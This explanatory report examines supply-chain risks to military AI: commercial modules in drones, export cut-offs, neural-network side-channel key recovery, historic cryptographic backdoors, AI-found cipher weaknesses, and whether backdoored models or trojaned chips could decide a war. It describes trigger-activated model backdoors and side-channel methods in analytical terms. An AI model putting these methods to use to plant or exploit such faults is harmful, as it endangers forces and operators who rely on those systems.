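Retesting the model does not check the board it runs on, and both sides buy much of their hardware abroad. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes an online catalogue of components it finds in Russian weapons. The entry *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (War & Sanctions, 2025) lists a Jetson Orin Nano, sold as a kit for developers, in a Russian version of an Iranian attack drone. The V2U drone runs on the Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025).

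Other examples include the Lancet-3, which the Institute for Science and International Security examined, and the Klin, which uses the older Jetson TX2 to acquire targets automatically (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*). In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence also identified an NVIDIA module in a new Russian missile (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026).

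Counts of foreign parts in Russian drones differ because researchers count different things. CSIS looked at 705 parts relevant to AI from Russian unmanned systems. American companies accounted for 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, while China supplied less than 9% of the total. Kohanets's *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report* cites a Ukrainian finding that 60% to 65% of components were Chinese, but that count covers the drones' parts in general, including circuit boards and navigation modules. CSIS also classifies parts by where the company is headquartered, so an American chip on a Chinese board counts as American.

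These finds show where the parts came from and that sanctions have not kept them out of Russia, but they are not evidence that anyone tampered with the parts. Russia relies on the United States, Ukraine's main supporter, for its drones' targeting computers, yet no public evidence suggests that this has let the United States disable or misdirect any of the drones. NVIDIA sells these modules worldwide for robots and cameras, and they reach Russia through intermediaries, so it would be hard to sabotage only the ones bound for Russian drones.

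### Confirmed cut-offs and sabotage

Ukraine depends on drone parts from China, which supports Russia. Tzoumas cites an estimate that up to 97% of the components in Ukrainian-made drones came from China. By autumn 2023, when Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month, Chinese companies had begun to cut sales to Ukrainian buyers, who had to go through networks of intermediaries. New Chinese export rules on drone parts took effect in September 2023. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* describes further limits in September 2024 on flight controllers, motors, radio modules and navigation cameras. The limits formally applied to Russia too, but CSIS points out that China kept supplying Russia with semiconductors and drone engines.

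Ukraine has since reduced this dependence but not ended it. It can now make a drone, including the circuit boards, without parts imported from China, but DroneXL (2026) reports that mass production of such drones is not close. The Snake Island Institute, a think tank in Kyiv, says that most critical components still pass through China. Ukraine also depends on China for some raw materials. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, reports that China limits or closely scrutinises Ukraine's access to permanent magnets, which motors need, and restricts exports of germanium, which is used in thermal sensors.

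In the best-documented cut-off of a Western company, China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024 for selling drones to Taiwan, where its only customer was the National Fire Agency. Skydio manufactured in the United States and had moved most of its component supply out of China, but it bought all its batteries from one Chinese provider, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, chief executive Bry told customers that each new drone would come with only one battery and that new battery sources would not be ready until the following spring. With one battery, a crew has to stop flying while the battery charges, even if the drone's processor is secure and its model is well tested.

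The reported cases of physical sabotage involve no AI. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence said the agency bought a large batch of FPV goggles, rigged them with explosives and had supposed Russian volunteers donate them to drone units (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims*). Russian Telegram channels had already reported goggles exploding, so the two sides' accounts agree on the main point. The evidence is weaker for booby-trapped spools of the fibre-optic cable that some drones use in place of radio. Khomenko's *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones* reports at least two deaths but cites only one Russian Telegram channel.

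The goggles operation shows how an intelligence service can use an informal supply chain. Units at war accept donated equipment and rarely have time to open it. An agency that can deliver explosives this way could probably also deliver a drone computer with altered software, which the recipients would find much harder to recognise. No such case has become public.

### Blue UAS and American limits on foreign drones

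Since December 2019, section 848 of that year's US defence act has barred the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China, with narrow exceptions. The ban also covers drones from elsewhere that use Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals, ground control systems or operating software. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones and critical parts for the American market, with some exceptions.

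Blue UAS is the Pentagon's list of drones and components that reviewers have checked for cybersecurity and for compliance with the rules on foreign parts. A military unit can buy from the list without repeating those checks, and a small drone maker can choose approved components instead of tracing each one to its source.

Section 848 concentrates on parts that could collect data, transmit it or take over the aircraft. That is sensible protection against spying, but its list of banned components does not include batteries, motors and magnets. The X10D, the military version of Skydio's drone, stayed on the Blue UAS list, according to Sacra's market research page *Neros prioritizes supply and jam resistance*. So a drone could meet the Pentagon's standard and still depend on a supplier that the Chinese government could cut off. A list meant to guarantee supply in wartime would have to cover every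 part the drone needs to fly, even if the part poses no spying risk.

Approval is also little guide to what a captor could learn from a drone. A drone made entirely from American parts reveals as much as any other if its weights are unencrypted, and a country-of-origin check does not test whether its compressed model still recognises trucks.

### Whether large numbers make up for poor security

Many officers and drone makers would answer that this much security is a luxury. Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024, according to a commentary published by RUSI. The commander of its drone forces, Robert Brovdi, credits drones with more than 90% of Russian battlefield losses. DroneXL reports that independent estimates are usually between a third and a half, still a remarkable share for weapons built largely from commercial parts.

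By a simple calculation, buying more drones at first looks better than hardening them. In an invented but plausible example, $10 million buys either 10,000 drones at $1,000 each or 2,500 hardened ones at $4,000 each. If 20% of the cheap drones and 30% of the hardened ones hit a target, the cheap fleet makes 2,000 hits and the hardened fleet makes 750. The hardened fleet would do better only if the cheap drones' hit rate fell below 7.5%.

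This reasoning works when drones fail independently. If each of 10 drones has a 20% chance of hitting a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the enemy has found a net that hides the target from the model all the drones share, all 10 may miss it, and sending another 10 would not help. A shared key that lets the enemy take control, or a magnet that every motor needs, creates the same problem. Relying on large numbers of drones can even make a supply cut-off worse, because the drones stay cheap only while Chinese parts keep arriving.

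Hardened drones usually share a model too, so anti-tamper features mainly delay the enemy in understanding it. A fleet of cheap drones can get some of the same benefit by changing its model often. If the enemy needs a month to copy a model and test it against new camouflage, a force that replaces its model every three weeks will do so before the enemy finishes, provided it can test each new model in time.

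Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Tzoumas that Ukraine has to accept higher risk because its survival is at stake, whereas the United States can still set a high standard. Drones bought in peacetime for a future war may sit in storage for years, while the model on board ages and spies have time to steal it. A force could store the airframes without a model and load a recent, tested one shortly before use.

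The case for making one-way drones cheap is strong, as long as each drone has its own keys, the model is easy to replace and the parts come from more than one country. The case is much weaker for the surveillance drone, which flies many missions, may carry a model trained on classified footage and connects to a network that other units depend on.

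## AI and cryptography on compromised hardware

The surveillance drone uses cryptography whenever it checks an update or sends video to its operator. In a symmetric cipher, both sides use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The most common is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001. In public-key cryptography, each party has a private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Two computers can use public keys to agree on a shared AES key, and a contractor can use its private key to sign a file so that others can check who issued it.

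AI and cryptography are connected in three ways, which tend to get mixed up in headlines about AI breaking encryption. Cryptography protects AI systems, for instance by encrypting model weights. AI helps people do cryptographic work, including attacking ciphers and the chips that run them. And attackers can sabotage cryptographic equipment, as intelligence services did long before machine learning could help them.

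### What the keys protect

Suppose the drone's contractor encrypts each new set of weights with AES, sends the AES key using public-key cryptography, and signs the file. An enemy who gets the AES key, perhaps from a captured drone, can read that model, but forging the contractor's signature does more damage because every drone in the fleet will accept sabotaged weights as a genuine update. Attestation, the basis of confidential computing, also relies on signatures, so it fails too if an enemy can forge them.

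### How machine learning reads a key from a chip

A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10 billion billion years. But AES processes the key as 16 bytes, each with only 256 possible values. If a device leaks enough information for an attacker to test each byte separately, the attacker needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) calls this divide and conquer.

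A longer key helps very little against such a leak. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes and takes about 8,192 guesses to recover, only twice as many as a 128-bit key.

The leak is a side channel. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, and a neural network can learn the pattern:

1. The attacker gets a device of the same type, gives it a known key, and records its emissions while it encrypts known data. Each recording is called a trace.
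2. For each trace, the attacker calculates a value that the chip must have handled along the way, which depends on one byte of the data and one byte of the key.
3. The network learns to estimate that value from the trace.
4. The attacker records traces from the target, whose key is unknown, while it encrypts data the attacker can see.
5. For each of the 256 possible key bytes, the attacker works out what the chip would have been handling and checks how well the network's estimates agree. The byte that agrees best over all the traces is probably the right one.

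The attacker then repeats this for the other 15 bytes. The network's prediction from each trace can be quite uncertain, because the attacker combines the evidence from many traces. If the right byte fits each trace only 1.2 times as well as a wrong one on average, it fits 65 traces together 1.2⁶⁵, or about 140,000, times as well.

In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025), a neural network recovered one byte of an AES-128 key from about 65 electromagnetic traces. The traces came from a public dataset recorded on an 8-bit microcontroller, a very simple chip, with a key that never changed. A modern drone computer runs many tasks at once, and the resulting noise obscures the signal. Direct attacks on real products can take millions of traces.

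Engineers can also hide the signal by masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that an attacker has to learn all of them to learn anything. However, according to *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025), designers built many defences around the limits of older statistical attacks, and deep learning overcomes some of those limits. The paper uses deep learning for defence, to find when a chip leaks so that its designers can fix the leaks.

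The first step is easier against a military that depends on commercial boards, because anyone can buy the same type of board to practise on. The fourth step is harder because the attacker must be close to a working device that holds the key, such as a server that an insider can reach or a captured drone that still has power.

AI can also extract information from encrypted messages without a key. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length or timing, from which a classifier may be able to tell a video feed from a chat or detect that a headquarters has become unusually busy. Armies analysed radio traffic this way long before computers. The usual protection is to send dummy messages to keep the volume constant.

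### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought it in 1970. The National Security Agency (NSA) helped design the machines so that it could read the customers' messages. The Germans gave up their stake in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

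Some of the machines produced a stream of characters that looked random but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. A customer who tested a machine would have seen it turn messages into apparent nonsense and decrypt them correctly. Finding the flaw took a good mathematician with access to the design. Several of the company's engineers noticed weaknesses, and one devised a cipher so strong that managers stopped production after about 50 machines.

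Some customers became suspicious but could not confirm their suspicions. Argentina suspected its Crypto AG machines after the Falklands War of 1982, but the company sent a mathematician who blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the operation. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western connections. Governments therefore did better by judging the seller than by judging the product, though a government that rejected every supplier with foreign connections today would have few chips left to buy.

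### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make cryptographic keys. The NSA largely wrote it, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. Anyone could read its whole design, which was not true of the machines Crypto AG sold to its customers.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. (Points on the curve can be added together, and multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of it.) To produce output, the generator calculates *sQ* and releases most of its horizontal coordinate. To update *s*, it calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the new value.

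If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they can multiply the output point by *d* to get *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. The attacker can then predict everything the generator produces, including keys.

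Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, about a year after the standard appeared. They couldn't show that anyone had *d*, because cryptographers consider it infeasible to calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*. In 2013, journalists using documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

Expert buyers could therefore tell that a backdoor was possible, but not whether one existed. Official certification didn't help, because the laboratories checked that a product followed the standard, and the weakness was in the standard. Cautious buyers didn't need proof, though, because they could use one of the other generators in the same document, which were faster and had no unexplained points.

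A later case at Juniper, a maker of network equipment, showed that an intruder can take over a backdoor. Juniper's firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with the company's own *Q*. In 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q* in Juniper's code, presumably with one whose *d* the intruder knew. Juniper announced the discovery only in December 2015. Like the hardware trojan that swaps 30 of a model's weights, the attack changed only a few numbers and left the product working.

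A buyer of AI hardware also has difficulty detecting sabotage in a chip's random number generator. Suppose a sabotaged generator makes 128-bit keys in which only 32 bits are unpredictable. There would be about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in under five seconds. The keys would still pass any ordinary statistical test for randomness.

### AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

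In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that its model Mythos Preview had found. One is on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering for protection against future quantum computers. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. This reduced the work of recovering a key from a small version of the scheme from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long, which removes most of its appeal.

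The other attack concerns AES-128, which scrambles data in 10 rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. Mythos sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At a trillion messages a second, encrypting them would take over a trillion years. The Pentagon's standard for classified systems is AES-256, which has 14 rounds.

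Mythos also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, but doesn't work on the full cipher.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), considers the HAWK attack much more important than the AES one, and notes that it combines well-known tools and needs no new mathematics. Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up well because their designers make them messy. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way to reverse the computation, and too few people have studied these structures to rule out better attacks, so AI has more to find there.

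Each attack cost about $100,000 to develop, an amount foreign intelligence services can easily afford, and they have no reason to publish their results. The Anthropic researcher who worked on HAWK wasn't an expert in the field. Checking results is slower; two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that the AES attack was correct.

Programming mistakes are a more immediate danger than mathematical flaws in ciphers. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many products use for encryption. An attacker can exploit such an error without weakening the cipher. The maker can usually fix the error with a patch, but the patch has to reach the device.

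### Why a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not break AES

In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computing. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that its model found the core of a faster algorithm without human input. Both companies' results have computer-checked proofs.

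The improvement appears only for enormous formulas, although it sounds alarming because anyone can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT formula. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the main term in the exponent of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), times an unstated constant. The table sets that constant to 1 and uses logarithms to base 2.

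| Variables (*n*) | Exponent, as a multiple of *n* |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.02 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 |

A formula for AES-128 needs thousands of variables because it has to describe every step of the cipher. With 10,000 variables, the algorithm would take about 2¹⁰²⁰⁰ steps by this rough calculation, whereas trying every key takes 2¹²⁸. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the 3-SAT programs people already use.

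The theorem concerns how an algorithm performs on the hardest formulas as they grow without limit, whereas a practical break concerns a cipher of fixed size, whose users need nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. AES could therefore have been weak even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been true, and the hypothesis's failure doesn't make AES weaker.

On 3 December, it was still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An efficient algorithm for all such problems would break most cryptography. But Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof that P equals NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use.

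### The undisclosed findings

Two announcements at the end of 2026 are more relevant to systems in service. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on them, but it would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice encryption. Rumours that AI had broken RSA, an older public-key system, were false.

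Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use (Faisal, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, 2026). US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography*, 2026).

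OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had each found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the companies haven't said which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or whether it requires a quantum computer. They say NIST's quantum-resistant standards are unaffected.

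The weaknesses are probably in older public-key cryptography, though nobody with access to the findings has said so publicly. The recommended change replaces older public-key systems but keeps AES, which would be an odd response to a flaw in AES. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will also stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key used by certificate authorities.

No published result breaks AES-256 or any other named cipher in military use. That fact is less reassuring after December than it was in July, when Anthropic could say that its attacks affected no production system. Some of the most sensitive military equipment uses secret ciphers, which outside researchers can't test. The NSA can test them, but an enemy that obtains a design could now use a capable model to attack it.

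### The NSA's timetable

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and nobody knows when one will exist. The NSA's replacement is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). It uses AES-256 for encryption, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. It also allows two older methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. CNSA 2.0 covers national security systems, which include most systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, weapons among them.

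NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) gives these dates, with exceptions for particular products:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 31 December 2030 | Operators must have phased out equipment that can't support it |
| 31 December 2031 | Use of the new algorithms becomes mandatory |
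| 2035 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant |

The advisory of 2 December urged operators to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, with the January deadline less than a month away (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Waiting is risky because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*). Satellite images used for training, for example, may still reveal years later what an agency could see and where it was looking.

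Firmware signatures are the most urgent part because the code that checks them often cannot be updated. A drone board bought today may be stuck with its original signature method for as long as it flies. If someone learns to forge that type of signature in 2033, the owner may have to replace the board.

Upgrading most of a network protects most of its messages but does much less to prevent impersonation, as NSA's Morgan Stern explains in March 2026 slides (Stern, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*). If 99% of devices have the new quantum-resistant algorithms, both ends have them on about 98% of connections (0.99 × 0.99). But in a network of 100,000 devices, an attacker able to forge old signatures could still impersonate any of the remaining 1,000. Only revoking the old credentials or letting them expire prevents this. The Pentagon plans to set up a quantum-resistant root for its certificates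 in 2027.

The new public-key algorithms have had less scrutiny than RSA. One precaution is a hybrid, which combines an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. Chrome and Mozilla recommend hybrids for websites. In 2024 the NSA said it had enough confidence in the new algorithms not to require hybrids, and argued that the added complexity can cause mistakes. AI's recent progress strengthens the case for using two algorithms, but a hybrid offers less protection if the companies found a way to attack the older one.

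The NSA also pointed out that more security products fail because of faulty implementation or configuration than because of weak algorithms. Like the older systems, ML-KEM needs good random numbers, and a board that leaks its AES key will still leak it after an upgrade to ML-KEM.

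## Whether these weaknesses add up to a strategic one

Leaky boards, poisoned models and cancelled contracts all hurt the armed force that suffers them, but most military equipment has faults and armies fight with it anyway. The weakness would be strategic if a rival could use it to decide a war, or to stop a country from fighting one. The argument that a rival could do so has four premises:

1. Armed forces come to depend on a few shared models and chips.
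2. A rival can reach these before a war, by planting a fault or finding one.
3. The rival can trigger the fault when it chooses.
4. The victim cannot detect or repair the fault in time.

All four premises have to be true of the same fault, which is difficult. A backdoor that responds to orange paint is easy to trigger, but the next version of the model may not contain it. A hardware trojan stays in the chip for years, but the attacker has to find a way to program it. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each premise has a 70% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole argument has a 24% chance of holding (0.7⁴).

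### The arithmetic of a shared part

Suppose a force has ten systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on the first day of a war. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten share a part that has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, that chance is about 1%.

| Arrangement | At least one fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
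| Two groups of five, each sharing a part | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten systems sharing one part | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Every row has the same average number of failed systems, 0.1. Sharing a part makes it less likely that any system fails, so the shared design will tend to look better in peacetime records. It does worse only when everything fails at once. Splitting the force between two suppliers makes total failure 100 times less likely, but doubles the chance of losing half the force.

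Real systems fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared risk. If only a tenth of each system's 1% risk of failure comes from a part that all ten share, the probability that all ten fail together is still about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times what it would be if their failures were independent.

These figures are for accidents, and an attacker gains even more when systems share a part. An attacker with an even chance of sabotaging each of ten unrelated systems would get all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, but would succeed half the time if the systems shared a part that the attacker had an even chance of sabotaging.

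### How much forces depend on the same products

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found in procurement data that a growing share of the Pentagon's AI spending goes to a handful of technology firms. The hardware supply is even more concentrated, because most vendors run their models on NVIDIA accelerators, which TSMC makes.

The best objection is that much of this use is shallow, and an officer who loses access to a chatbot can still write the memo by hand. Adoption will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the Pentagon builds the policy, staff and infrastructure to spread it, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks.

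But those early adopters include the people who choose targets. The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work of a 2,000-person cell with about 20 people. If Maven failed, going back would be hard because the other 1,980 trained analysts would not be in reserve. The premise is well supported for targeting and chips, but weakly supported for office work.

### Reaching the parts before a war

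A rival has many possible ways in, from lapsed web domains to a contractor's repair scripts, and it would be surprising if all of them were closed. It may not even have to plant anything, because China can get many of the accelerators that the Pentagon uses and search them for flaws like the one behind the GPUThor attack. In January 2026, the United States began to allow some sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, which is similar to the H100. Smuggled machines also reach China, as NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators in December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

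Intelligence services can also approach a supplier's staff. Lawmakers are investigating Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), addressed to senators, says that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Even if the suspicion is right, gaining access to an executive falls far short of altering a chip.

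Sceptics can reply that an attacker who reaches a commercial product has not necessarily reached a weapon. The military retrains models on its own data, and Warnecke and colleagues' trojan required access to the chip again after it was in use. This is a good objection to planted faults but a weaker one to faults that a rival discovers, because the military receives those along with the product.

### Triggering the fault on the right day

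The most developed objection comes from research on cyber conflict. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation usually gets less of the other two. Maschmeyer's case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine found that cyber operations had delivered limited value. A follow-up, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), adds that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That tendency would apply to a surprise attack on an enemy's whole drone fleet, which is a highly important and urgent goal.

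Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that this assessment ignores several key factors. AI backdoors may be one exception to it. An attacker can spend years planting a backdoor before a war starts, then trigger it in an afternoon by painting a pattern the model recognizes, without sending anything into the enemy's network.

The fault is difficult to preserve until then. If a backdoor has an 80% chance of surviving each update and the vendor updates the model every quarter, its chance of surviving three years is 0.8¹², or about 7%. The attacker also can't easily check whether it still works. Driving a painted truck past an enemy drone in peacetime would test the backdoor but might also reveal it, and the attacker might never see the model's output. A general is unlikely to base a war plan on a backdoor that may have stopped working without anyone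 noticing.

Faults in chips last longer because operators don't replace accelerators every quarter. But exploiting many of them requires running code on the victim's machine, and on an isolated network the attacker may be unable to start that code at a particular time. This premise has the least evidence of the four.

### Finding and repairing the fault in time

Testing before deployment will not find every weakness. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the US Air Force's process cannot test for every potential cyber threat. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, also point out that engineers often can't patch a flaw in a machine learning model the way they would patch ordinary software.

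However, a force can respond without understanding the fault by going back to an earlier model, switching to another vendor's, or relying on radar. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) recommend building robust models and combining data from different sensors, which they expect to make attacks require vastly more resources. They also recommend support teams that can quickly detect and respond to attacks on AI systems.

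That is a strong reply when the failure is obvious, because if every drone in a squadron turns back, somebody will ask why within minutes. It is much weaker when the failure goes unnoticed, as with the 20 painted launchers that the sabotaged detector ignored. Nobody then has a reason to go back to last month's model, which may have the same backdoor anyway.

Whether a model can be fixed or replaced in time depends on how long the war lasts. Replacing Claude on classified networks took more than six months, while the campaign against Iran for which Stanley gave figures lasted 38 days. A long war like the one in Ukraine leaves time to find a fault, retrain the model and send out new drones. A rival hoping to win through hidden sabotage would therefore need a short war, probably one decided in its first days.

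### What the sceptics get right

Ordinary mistakes probably do more harm than sabotage. In the reconnaissance example, the detector misses 5 launchers in every 100 without a backdoor, and the backdoor hides another 19. If there is one chance in 100 that a given model carries such a backdoor, sabotage hides an average of 0.19 launchers in every 100, and ordinary error misses about 26 times as many. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar point about language models, which she calls highly inaccurate in work that requires precision. She also doubts that people checking the output can catch every mistake.

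Averages understate the danger of sabotage, because an enemy would hide the launchers that matter most. Still, a ministry would be wrong to spend its whole budget looking for backdoors and do nothing about a 5% miss rate.

Misuse can also happen without an enemy plan. Cody thinks the largest risk from the Pentagon's chatbots is "data, people, and discipline", and recalls that military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments. An Electronic Frontier Foundation paper, described in ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*, warned that different countries' or units' systems could interact in unanticipated ways. This could happen even if all the models involved were working as designed.

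A hidden fault may also work only once. Once analysts notice that the launchers they missed all had the same mark, they will look for it everywhere. An attacker therefore has reason to save the fault for a moment important enough to justify using it, and that moment may never come. This makes sabotage rarer, but a single use could still do serious harm if it came at the start of an invasion.

Finally, an army has cheaper ways to blind an enemy. Smith and Ingram note that attacks on AI developed in academic research often take little account of operational conditions and may fail in the real world. Jammers, nets and inflatable decoy launchers are crude, but an army can test, replace and reuse them. A study published by the Atlantic Council describes how an enemy can attack each of AI's three ingredients (data, algorithms and computing power) by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means. A physical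 attack, such as a missile strike on a data centre, does not depend on which version of a model is running there.

Sabotaging military AI looks like a poor substitute for missiles and jammers. It makes most sense as a supplement to ordinary attacks in the first hours of a war, or in peacetime for an attacker who wants to deny responsibility. Firing a missile in peacetime would start a war, and everyone could see who fired it.

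### China's questions about the H20

Rivals of the United States face the same problem when they use American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 accelerator. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who supposedly considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It cited no test of the chip. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since American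 officials had said publicly that selling the H20 could slow the growth of NVIDIA's Chinese competitor Huawei.

NVIDIA denied the suspicion the same day. Its later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The argument is sound for chips that everyone uses. If NVIDIA built a switch into every H200, a thief who obtained the code could turn off American data centres. The argument is less reassuring for the H20, because a switch in a chip made for China would mostly endanger Chinese customers. A Chinese buyer worried about deliberate sabotage is therefore somewhat safer with the H200, which Americans also use.

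Outsiders have no good way to tell whether NVIDIA's chips contain a backdoor. China published no proof of one, and NVIDIA can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors lacks one.

American policy has since made the Chinese worry more reasonable. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips, possibly by having each one answer a signal that reveals its location. NVIDIA privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that this was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December 2026 the company was planning to make some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A customer who can't inspect the firmware has to trust the vendor that it only checks the chip's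 location and can't, for example, switch the chip off.

### What the Chinese military buys

The Chinese military's tenders suggest that parts of it want American chips, although Huang has said that it "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 NVIDIA H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

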